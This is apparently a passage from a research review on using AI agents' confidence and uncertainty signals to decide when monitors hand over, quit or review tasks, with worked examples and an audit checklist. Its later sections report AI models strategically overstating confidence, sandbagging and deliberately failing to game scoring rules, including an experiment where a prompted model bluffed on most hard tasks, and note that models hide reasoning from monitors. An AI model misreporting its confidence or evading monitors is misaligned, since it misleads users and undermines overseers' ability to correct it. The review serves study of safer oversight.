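$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

If the only choice is between continuing and intervening, the monitor should intervene when the advantage is positive. With more options, it should pick the action with the highest Q.

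Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing over to an expert costs 0.05. In two cases, A and B, the agent has an 80% chance of failing, so continuing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In Case A the agent has been searching the wrong rooms, and an expert would succeed 90% of the time. In Case B almost no time is left, and an expert would succeed only 20% of the time. Handing over is then worth

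$$\text{A: } 0.9 - 0.1 - 0.05 = 0.75, \qquad \tau = 1.35$$
$$\text{B: } 0.2 - 0.8 - 0.05 = -0.65, \qquad \tau = -0.05$$

The monitor should hand over in A and quit in B, which averages 0.375 if the cases are equally common. A monitor given only the 80% estimate must treat the cases alike, and its best option is to hand over in both, which averages 0.05. Better calibration would not help, because the 80% estimate is already exactly right.

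In some settings, a monitor needs only the risk of failure to decide when to intervene. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a risk threshold is optimal when the advantage of intervening always rises with risk. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a checker who is always right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and using the checker subtracts 0.1. If the chance of failure is p, continuing is worth (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p and checking is worth 0.9, so the monitor should check whenever p is above 1/15, or about 7%. A risk threshold stops being optimal when the helper tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent.

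### Trying every action from the same point

Ordinary records show only the result of the action taken. To learn what the alternatives would have led to, Zhang and colleagues used simulated environments that they could replay. They returned an agent to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original run, and then separately tried continuing, handing over and quitting. They trained a monitor on these results. In use, the monitor receives only the record up to the decision and does not test any actions.

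The main test used ALFWorld, the household-task simulation, with two small agents (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and the simulator's own planner as the expert. The researchers measured regret, how far the value of the monitor's choice fell short of the best result obtained from the same point. They kept the monitor's 26 inputs, type of model and method of setting thresholds the same, and changed only what it learned to predict. The monitor in the last row uses two predictions, so it needs a slightly different decision rule.

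| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Value of letting the agent continue | 0.451 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 |
| Value of continuing and value of handing over | 0.069 |

Predicting the value of handing over, rather than whether the agent would fail, cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Predicting the advantage, which is the value of handing over minus the value of continuing, did slightly less well because it cannot show when to quit. If continuing is worth −0.9 and handing over is worth −0.5, the advantage is 0.4, which favors handing over even though quitting is better than either.

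The researchers tried each action only once at each decision point, so luck could have decided some comparisons. When they repeated continuing and handing over five times at 72 points, the best action changed at only 4.2% of them. The result also held in a second set of tests, which spread decision points through each attempt. In those tests, a standard monitor triggered by failure risk had a regret of 0.286, no better than handing over every time (0.263).

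The failure predictions were reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But where the predicted risk was above 70%, handing over was the best choice at 46% of points and quitting was best at 48%. The two kinds of points were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them.

Recalibration could not separate them either, because it keeps the scores in the same order. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agents' stated confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006. Regret was still 0.318 after they chose new thresholds. Recalibration would have helped an operator who took the threshold from a formula, such as the 1/15 above, but not one who tuned it on past results.

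### A test with a real handover

The simulator's planner is an unusually good helper, so the researchers also ran 300 new ALFWorld tasks in which GPT-5.4 took over. The monitor now decided after every step whether to hand over the task. The average value includes a small penalty for each step and each handover.

| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent alone | 0% | 24% | 76% | −0.719 |
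| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | −0.391 |
| Monitor that predicts failure | 48% | 37% | 36% | −0.146 |
| Monitor trained on intervention results | 35% | 45% | 27% | 0.020 |

In the remaining attempts, the monitor quit. The monitor trained on intervention results handed tasks to GPT-5.4 less often and succeeded more often. It also did better than handing over every task, presumably because the small agents solved some tasks that GPT-5.4 did not.

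This comparison is harder to interpret than the replay test because the two monitors differed in design as well as in what they learned. The scoring also penalizes failure heavily, and quitting every task at the first decision would have scored −0.010, nearly matching the best monitor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit.

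### Where the gains were small

Gains were much smaller outside ALFWorld. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a difference that could be due to chance.

On the two reasoning tests, the only help available was the same model answering again with a calculation or a search, so choosing well when to use it could not improve results much. When the researchers substituted a helper that was always right, the monitor's advantage on GSM8K grew from 0.028 to 0.127. On HotpotQA it barely changed (0.043 to 0.052), perhaps because the failure risk already provided most of the information needed to decide when to intervene.

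Predicting the intervention's result was sometimes worse than predicting failure. In one variant, the ALFWorld expert stopped after two steps. Monitors that predicted only the expert's success or only the value of handing over had regrets of 0.358 and 0.316, compared with 0.232 for predicting failure. Only the monitor that predicted both values did better, with a regret of 0.106.

All the base agents had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also depends on restoring an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator, but an operator can't unsend an email to find out what would have happened otherwise. Testing both options, continuing and handing over, took about twice as long as only letting the agent continue. In a separate test with four actions, a quarter of the extra trials produced 92% of the gain.

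### Interventions can ruin successful attempts

Intervening can also make an agent more likely to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict agents' failures, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. On HotpotQA, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful version of the intervention. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 points.

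Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that the intervention rescues and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain in the main results was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a trial before any deployment. It gives only a rough estimate of d when successes are rare, since 50 tasks at this success rate include only five or six of them.

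Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, studied when help does the most good. They replayed 1,864 attempts by two agents, with 31 and 35 billion parameters, and tried four kinds of help after every step except the last: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures identified failing attempts with an AUROC of up to 0.73. The same measures were poor at identifying when to intervene, and even the best had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of advice at each step. Giving advice at a random step also lowered the average score of successful attempts by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

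Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured benefits and gave it a harm budget, a target limit on the share of successful attempts it may disturb. The monitor raised average performance by 7.8 points across 12 combinations of agent, test and timing. Stated confidence was much less useful as a trigger, because one agent reported 100% confidence at 86% of its steps.

### Simple triggers that save money

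Two systems nevertheless report good results from plain uncertainty thresholds. In both, a cheap model does the work and an expensive one takes over when the cheap model seems unsure. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use the probabilities of the L tokens in the action that the small model proposes:

$$u = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, u is about 0.11, and at 0.5 it is about 0.69. When u exceeds a threshold, the large model chooses that one action, and then the small model resumes. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice attempts so that the large model would be called about five times per attempt.

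Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, use the small model's activations h instead. They compare them with the average activations from its earlier successes and failures:

$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h)$$

Each d is a distance, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary, so a high score means the current state looks more like past failures. LEASH checks the score before the task begins and after every action. Once the large model takes over, it keeps the task, but the small model continues to follow along. If the small model's score is high at a later check, the large model has to reconsider its next action.

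The table shows one pairing of models for each system.

| | ReDAct | LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 400 household tasks (ALFWorld) | 262 desktop computer tasks (OSWorld) |
| Small and large model | Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Claude Opus 5 |
| Share handed over | About 15% of steps | 64% of tasks |
| Success, small model alone | 68.3% | 37.4% |
| Success, random handover | 77.0% | 61.7% |
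| Success, uncertainty trigger | 80.8% | 73.7% |
| Success, large model alone | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Cost, uncertainty trigger | $16.25 in total | $0.41 per task |
| Cost, large model alone | $45.21 in total | $0.51 per task |

Both systems matched the large model's success rate and cut costs by 64% and 19%, but 19% and 26% of tasks still failed.

Comparison with random handovers shows how much of the gain came from the uncertainty signal. For ReDAct, random handovers produced 8.7 points of the 12.5-point gain. The remaining 3.8 points are not much more than chance variation in this pairing, although uncertainty also beat random handovers in the other pairings. LEASH beat its random baseline by 12 points, but that baseline apparently lacked the later checks on the large model. Without those checks, LEASH solved 67.9% of the tasks, so roughly half of its lead came from choosing when to hand over.

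These triggers can work with fairly weak signals. LEASH's score during a task had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for the two small models with published figures. The large model is usually better, so an unnecessary handover mainly wastes money, less than a cent per call in ReDAct and about 40 cents per task in LEASH. Handing over based on even a slightly informative signal can therefore cost less than using the large model throughout. Wang and colleagues note that their score estimates the risk of failure rather than the benefit of handing over, and that it could mislead when both models struggle with the same tasks.

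Li and colleagues tested ReDAct's trigger in their replays, with mixed results. On AppWorld, using the trigger during an attempt changed the success rate from 69.0% to 69.4% for one agent and from 65.5% to 64.3% for the other. On ALFWorld, it raised the second agent's success rate from 52.5% to 69.4%, but intervening once in every attempt raised it to 69.0%. This was not a full replication, because they allowed only one intervention per attempt, while ReDAct can call the large model repeatedly.

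### Triggers meant to prevent harm

A trigger that saves effort can afford to miss some failures, because each one costs little and the savings add up over many tasks. This is not true if a single missed failure could cost more than all the savings. Suppose a mistake would cause a loss L, a review costs c, and the reviewer would prevent the loss with probability s. A review is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{sL}$$

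If the review costs $5 and always works, the threshold for intervening is a 25% chance of failure when a mistake would waste $20, and a 0.01% chance when it could destroy records worth $50,000. No test described so far shows that a model can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. Agents are also usually overconfident about long tasks, which makes them more likely to underestimate a risk that is above the threshold.

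*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can try a reversible action despite some doubt, while the same doubt may be unacceptable if the action can't be undone. For this reason, some designs do not rely on confidence for dangerous actions. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for when agents should contact people, has one trigger for low confidence and a separate one for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or transferring money. The second trigger applies however confident the agent is. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which an agent should ask for explicit confirmation before a high-stakes, irreversible action.

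Timing also matters more when actions are irreversible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, so assessing its harm means counting everything that follows from it. Help is therefore most valuable before the agent takes such an action, and a warning that becomes accurate only afterwards is of little use. Lin and colleagues suggest that blocking whole classes of irreversible actions may limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are unreliable.

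The usual measures of a signal's quality treat all failures alike. If a test contains 1,000 minor failures and one disaster, a signal that ranks the disaster as the safest case loses at most 0.001 in AUROC. Measuring protection against harm requires weighting failures by severity. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, for example, Anthropic graded its coding agent's actions from 0, for a fully reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company.

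An alarm's usefulness also depends on how well the person reviewing it responds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many commands stop reading them closely. According to the website Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Setting the threshold so low that a person must review almost everything could therefore reduce s, the chance that the person prevents the loss.

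Automatic checks also miss some dangerous actions. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's figures of a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a miss rate of 17% on real "overeager" actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a checker with these rates would classify 99.6% of actions correctly but still miss about one in six dangerous ones.

### Success is not safety

The success estimates discussed so far predict whether the agent will complete its task, but a completed task can still do harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the quickest way is to delete the only backups. The agent may report a 99% chance of success and be perfectly calibrated, because deleting the backups does free the space. A monitor that intervenes only when confidence is low would let the agent delete them.

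A low-confidence trigger could stop harmful tasks less often as agents become more capable. A more capable agent is more likely to complete such a task, so an accurate estimate of its success would be higher. This also applies when a user deliberately asks for something harmful.

A monitor for harm has to judge the action and its consequences. It could ask the agent for a separate estimate of the chance of serious damage, but an agent that accurately estimates its chance of completing a task may still misjudge this risk. Someone would have to test its estimates of the risk against cases in which agents caused damage.

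## What if the model gains from misreporting its confidence?

A model that gains when a monitor lets it continue has an incentive to overstate its confidence, even if it can estimate its chances of success accurately. In one experiment, a language model had exact information about its chance of success but still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The researchers had told the model to act strategically, and it is much less clear how often models misreport their confidence for gain in ordinary use. Rewarding accurate forecasts doesn't always solve the problem, because the usual scoring rules make honest reporting the best strategy only if the report doesn't affect what happens next.

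### Error and misreporting

A model that is overconfident by mistake and one that exaggerates for gain can report the same confidence level. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish the two by their causes. A misleading statement may be a side effect of training, for example if confident-sounding text earned good ratings. They call it strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and makes the statement for that reason. Strategic misreports of confidence include feigned certainty, concealed doubt and sandbagging, in which a model understates what it can do.

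The cause of a model's overconfidence matters because recalibration can correct a stable error, but a model that exaggerates to get approval may start reporting 97% once 90% no longer gets it. Evaluators can test for this by changing what the model gains from reporting high confidence while keeping the tasks the same. An error unrelated to that gain should stay about the same size.

### How high confidence could come to pay

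A model can be rewarded for overstating its confidence without anyone intending it. Suppose a company charges for every task its agent takes on, and tests two equally capable versions. One reports its real chance of success and the other adds 20 percentage points. Users give more tasks to the second version, so the company earns more from it and keeps it. This can happen even if neither version has any goal concerning revenue. Training on human ratings, as discussed earlier, could have the same effect.

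*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists other ways a model could start to exploit the effects of its forecasts. The model may learn to search for whichever output will score best. It may also learn to pursue accuracy on historical data, where its forecasts could not affect outcomes, and continue to pursue it in a setting where they can.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this conflict as a game between an AI agent and a user. In each of two rounds, the agent privately learns its chance of success at a task, which is 85% if the task is easy and 15% if it is hard. It then reports one of those two numbers. The user either delegates the task for a fee of 0.10 or does it personally, which always succeeds but takes effort valued at 0.50. A completed task is worth 1 to the user. The agent earns the fee even if it fails.

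The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. The user is also unsure of the agent's ability. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user sees the outcome of a round only after delegating the task, so turning the agent down produces no evidence of failure.

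Doing the task personally is worth 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 to the user. Delegating is worth

$$\text{easy: } 0.85 - 0.10 = 0.75, \qquad \text{hard: } 0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$$

so the user should delegate only the easy tasks, and would break even at a 60% chance of success. Now suppose the task is hard, but the agent claims 85% and the user believes it. The agent earns 0.10 instead of nothing, and the user's expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.05.

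A careful user would allow for such bluffs. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, half of all agents are strategic, and the strategic ones always claim 85%. Out of 100 tasks, the user then gets high reports on the 50 easy ones and on 25 of the hard ones. The success rate after a high report is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.85 + 25 \times 0.15}{75} \approx 61.7\%$$

This is just above 60%, so the user still delegates, but gains less than 0.02 per delegated task instead of 0.25.

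### Why honesty breaks down

Suppose the user expected every agent to be honest. A failure after an 85% report would then look like bad luck, since honest agents also fail 15% of the time after such a report, and it would not hurt the agent's reputation. A strategic agent could therefore claim 85% on every hard task without penalty, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds, except when the report doesn't affect the agent's earnings.

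Concern for its reputation can still limit how often the agent bluffs. Let δ be the weight it puts on this round's fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. With the mix of agents and tasks above, a single failure after a high report ends the user's trust, while a low report keeps it. On a hard task, the agent's expected earnings are

$$\text{bluff: } 0.10\,[\delta + 0.15(1-\delta)], \qquad \text{honest: } 0.10\,(1-\delta)$$

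The agent gains more by bluffing when δ is above 0.85(1 − δ), or about 0.46. A more patient agent does worse if it bluffs every time, but it still does not become honest. It bluffs on some hard tasks, because a failure looks more like bad luck when bluffs are rarer.

Greater trust can encourage bluffing. If the user starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is capable, the agent's reputation survives a failure. A strategic agent then does best by bluffing on every hard task, no matter how patient it is.

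In this game, an agent gains from understating its confidence much less often than from overstating it. A low report on a hard task hides a likely failure from the user, but it is accurate, so it isn't an understatement. A low report on an easy task normally gives up a fee with no benefit to the agent. It can help the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. That requires the user to believe that fewer than half of all agents are honest, because honest agents give high reports on easy tasks. Even then, the agent also overstates its confidence on some hard tasks.

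Outside the game, a model might gain more from understating its ability, for example if a poor result would spare it from restrictions. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers prompted or fine-tuned models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their prompt stated the model's true chance of success, the user's beliefs about it and the weight on each round. They tested 100 combinations of beliefs and weights and asked 20 times about each kind of task in each combination, for 4,000 queries. They calculated how a perfectly rational user would respond instead of recruiting real users.

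The model claimed an 85% chance on 56.0% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. The prompt gave the true probability, so poor self-knowledge cannot explain the false reports. The model bluffed less than a perfect strategist would. In a group of cases where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed 71.6% of the time.

This restraint apparently came from misjudgement rather than honesty. Before choosing, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each report. Its figures implied that the user would accept a high report 68% of the time, when in these cases the user was certain to accept. When it expected a higher payoff from one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

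The prompt's wording also affected the result. Four other wordings produced false high reports on 62% to 86% of hard tasks, so the headline figure of 56% is the lowest of the five.

### What the bluffing cost

Arghal and colleagues measured the harm as a share of the gain from delegation, which is how much higher the user's payoff is with an honest agent than with no agent. A user who took every report at face value lost 68% of that gain because of the model's reporting. Of this loss, 71% came from missing information that no user could recover, even one who knew exactly how often the model bluffed. A better-informed user could have avoided the rest.

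A simplified case shows why knowing about the bluffs doesn't fix the problem. Suppose all agents are strategic and report as the model did, and half of the tasks are easy. The success rate after a high report is then

$$\frac{0.983 \times 0.85 + 0.560 \times 0.15}{0.983 + 0.560} \approx 59.6\%$$

which is just below the break-even point. A user who knows this does every task personally and gets 0.50 each time, while an honest agent would have raised the average to 0.625. Distrust prevents the user from being exploited, but it cannot show which high reports are true.

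The 68% figure assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the last round, though the experiment measured only the model's choices in the opening round. It also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When Arghal and colleagues checked the second assumption on 20 combinations, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often in the less able role, so the loss is probably somewhat overstated.

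### The same conflict on real questions

In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues had the model estimate its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. For each pair of results, they asked the same question once plainly and once inside the game, and the model could report any confidence from 0 to 100%. The table shows the results from 1,088 pairs, which used 478 different questions.

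| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers with at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher reported confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. The reports also became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and 56% of all reports in the game were exactly 100%. For a monitor, this loss is more serious than the higher average confidence, because recalibration cannot reverse it.

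### When a high report earns approval

The user in the game can punish a bluff only by withdrawing trust. An operator might instead grade the agent's reports with the Brier score, which normally gives honest reports the best expected score. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes a forecast does not affect the predicted event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

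A forecaster may care about the decision even if the outcome stays the same. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studied experts who want the decision maker to choose a particular option, and proposed compensating them when the decision maker chooses a different one. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) examined what an operator can do without such payments.

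In their example, the operator wants to approve every task with at least a 40% chance of success. Overstating that chance by d adds d² to the agent's expected Brier penalty, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in the same units. The agent will therefore overstate by up to 30 percentage points (0.30² = 0.09) to get approval. With a 40% threshold, it could get approval for tasks with only a 10% chance of success. Raising the threshold to 70% limits approval to tasks with at least a 40% chance.

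Raising the approval threshold therefore leads to the right approvals, but not to honest reports. Every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% reports exactly 70%, so recalibration cannot separate them. The operator also has to know how much the agent values approval compared with its score, which would be hard to establish for a trained model.

### When a low report means nobody tries the task

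That calculation assumes that every report eventually gets a score. If the monitor stops a task, there is usually no outcome to score. Suppose the monitor rejects every report below 60%, and the operator pays 1 minus the Brier penalty for each task attempted. An agent with a 15% chance earns nothing by reporting it, but by claiming 60% it can expect

$$1 - (0.60 - 0.15)^2 - 0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.67$$

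If the operator applies the penalty without adding the 1, the incentive reverses. An agent with an 85% chance loses 0.1275 on average by reporting honestly and nothing by reporting a number low enough for rejection. Adding a constant to a score normally doesn't change the best report, but here it determines whether the agent gains by overstating or understating its confidence.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give a similar example in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, which they credit to Othman and Sandholm. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast is 67% for solar and 40% for wind, and the company pays an expert for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. The expert believes that solar has only a 33% chance and agrees with the wind forecast. If the expert reports this honestly,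 the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert reports 33% for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert can expect to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require the decision maker to take every available action with some probability. For a monitor, this means letting some tasks run despite a low report. If it runs a share π of the tasks with a given report and multiplies their penalties by 1/π, the expected penalty per task is

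$$\pi \times \frac{1}{\pi} \times \text{Brier} = \text{Brier}$$

so the agent can't escape its score by getting itself rejected. The price is that the monitor must sometimes allow the tasks it most wants to stop. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when failure could destroy real data.

Another solution is to make forecasters compete. Hudson scores each forecaster by how much better it does than the others. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the decision towards a more predictable outcome, because the others' scores rise as well. Hudson proves that, if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, this lets the decision maker choose the best action without randomising. In a toy environment, training on this objective also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

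### When the forecaster can change the outcome

An agent that performs the task it forecasts can also make its forecast come true. Suppose honest effort has a 70% chance of success and the agent reports 70%. Its expected Brier score is

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

If the model fails on purpose and predicts certain failure, it gets a perfect score of 0. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raised the same concern about human forecasters in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. For example, employees who bet on whether a product will be released might profit from sabotaging it. Rewarding success as well as accurate prediction helps. Under the RLCR reward described earlier, honest effort would receive 0.49 in this example and deliberate failure would receive 0.

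A report can also change the outcome without any sabotage. Suppose an operator gives more computing time to tasks with higher reported confidence, so that a report of q produces a true chance of success of 0.3 + 0.5q. The only accurate report is 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But the expected Brier score works out as

$$(q - 0.3 - 0.5q)^2 + (0.3+0.5q)(0.7-0.5q) = 0.30 - 0.1q$$

which improves all the way up to q = 1. The agent does best by reporting 100%, even though its true chance is then only 80%.

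Researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where an inaccurate performative forecast scores best. In the paper's simulations, the best-scoring reports were often off by more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close to the accurate one as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a theoretical setting where the user can audit the forecaster.

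The distortion can do serious harm. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one group, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts exactly 70%, these patients don't get the extra care, and its expected Brier score is 0.13 (lower is better). If it predicts 71%, they get the care and most of them survive, but its expected score is about 0.42. The model therefore gets its best expected score by predicting 70%, which leaves the patients without the extra care.

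### Does this happen in ordinary use?

The prompt in the Confidence Game experiment called the model "STRATEGIC", explained that such an agent's report need not match its true chance, and told the model to maximise its payoff. A model that bluffs under this prompt is therefore following instructions. The same objection applies to the mathematics test, because the prompt for the game used the same label.

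The experiment shows that the model can adjust false reports to its incentives. When the user would trust a high report, the model's bluffing rate rose by 12 to 16 percentage points once the weight on the current fee was high enough to make bluffing more profitable. An operator who tells an agent to win as much work as possible might unintentionally cause similar behaviour. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with the payoffs but without giving the model permission to mislead.

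Ordinary overconfidence is weak evidence that a model is misreporting for gain. The studies of long tasks and coding agents in earlier sections did not vary what the model stood to gain from reporting high confidence, so they cannot distinguish strategy from error. Some of their results fit error better. Models are often underconfident on easy questions, which would be odd for a model seeking approval. In the coding-contract test by Barkan and colleagues, the models also acted on their inflated forecasts and lost money, whereas a model that was only pretending to be confident would have turned those contracts down.

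Shi, Zhang and colleagues say that tests for strategic misreporting are still at an early stage. Besides changing the incentives, researchers can check whether a model's actions match its statements, probe its activations, or read its written reasoning for signs of a plan to mislead. The last method is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

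## What should an audit show before a monitor relies on these signals?

An audit should show that acting on a signal leads to better decisions than following a simple rule, under the conditions where the monitor will be used. Researchers have carried out most parts of such an audit, usually in simulators or on short questions, but no study in the table covers every part for one system.

| Step | Published examples | Still a proposal |
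|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision the signal will drive | Zhang and colleagues scored monitors by the value of their decisions | Doing this for decisions that could cause serious harm |
| 2. Obtain outcomes that do not depend on the model's word | Prasad simulated futures; Kaddour and colleagues used a benchmark's own tests | Learning what would have happened on tasks the monitor stopped |
| 3. Test the cases where the signal would change the decision | Prasad in games; Zhang and colleagues in simulated tasks | Doing this for agents that act on real systems |
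| 4. Measure discrimination as well as calibration | Finlay and colleagues; Kaddour and colleagues | Samples of long tasks large enough to settle the ranking |
| 5. Repeat under shifted conditions, other wordings and incentives to misreport | Salem and colleagues; Karmakar and Chatterjee; Arghal and colleagues | Testing incentives without telling the model to be strategic |
| 6. Compare with a simple baseline | Joshi used a uniform guess; Prasad used the predicted mean | Making a better result than the baseline a condition of use |
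| 7. Recheck after every model change | Cao tested an outcome predictor on new agents | A routine recheck before each update |

### Start from the decision

The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices uses a legal definition of validation as objective evidence that the requirements "for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". For a monitor, the intended use includes the threshold, who takes over, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

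Decision curve analysis, one of the methods the FDA lists for risk scores, takes these details into account. Suppose a monitor checks every task whose reported risk of failure is at least t. Its net benefit over n tasks is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{failures caught}}{n} - \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{needless checks}}{n}$$

The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight of a needless check against a caught failure. An operator who sets t at 20% would accept four needless checks to catch one failure, so each needless check has a weight of 0.25.

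The imaginary model from the first section gave half of 1,000 tasks a 10% chance of success and the other half 60%, and was right about both. At t = 50%, the monitor checks the first half, catching 450 failures and making 50 needless checks. That gives a net benefit of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, compared with 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 for checking everything. At t = 20%, every task's chance of failure is above the threshold, so the monitor checks them all and the model's reports add nothing, even though they are well calibrated.

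The choice of test cases should also depend on the decision. Prasad's audit refuted about 94% of the trade-offs in the top 0.5% of the ranking in Breakout and Seaquest, but almost none below the top quarter. A random sample of 49 states would have included about one from the top 2%, and the result would have looked reassuring. Prasad instead took seven states from each of seven bands of the ranking. Similarly, an audit of a monitor with a threshold should sample heavily from the tasks the threshold lets through and from those just on either side of it.

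### Outcomes the model cannot influence

The outcomes can come from hidden tests, a simulator or people who inspect the finished work. Those people should not see the model's confidence, because it could sway them. The FDA recommends that the people who establish the right answer not see a medical device's output, and that the device's users not see the right answer. It also recommends keeping test data away from developers, who might otherwise adjust the model to fit it.

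The grader's error rate has to be lower than the failure rate the audit is trying to establish. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of correct answers as failures, it will report about six failures among 300 high-confidence answers that are all correct, and the audit cannot show a failure rate below 1%. Karmakar and Chatterjee kept the full text of every reply, so they could correct their faulty grading without running the models again.

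A signal can also look more accurate than it is when cases drop out of the test. The FDA describes two imaginary phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app may appear more accurate only because it excluded the difficult cases. The FDA advises developers to count the rejected cases and recalculate the results as if the device got them all wrong. An auditor could do the same with unreadable confidence reports and lost results. If 9 of 900 tasks with known results failed and another 100 results are missing, the failure rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%.

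### Checking the audit against known answers

An audit can also be wrong. Prasad's first two were, in opposite directions.

Prasad's first audit simulated many futures from one moment by copying the game and restarting it from each copy. Copying the game also duplicated its random-number generator, so every copy replayed the same future. The real spread of returns appeared to be zero, and the audit counted all the reported risk as false. The software gave no error message, and Prasad noticed the problem only because a game that places objects at random behaved identically every time. Restarting each copy's generator from a different number fixed it.

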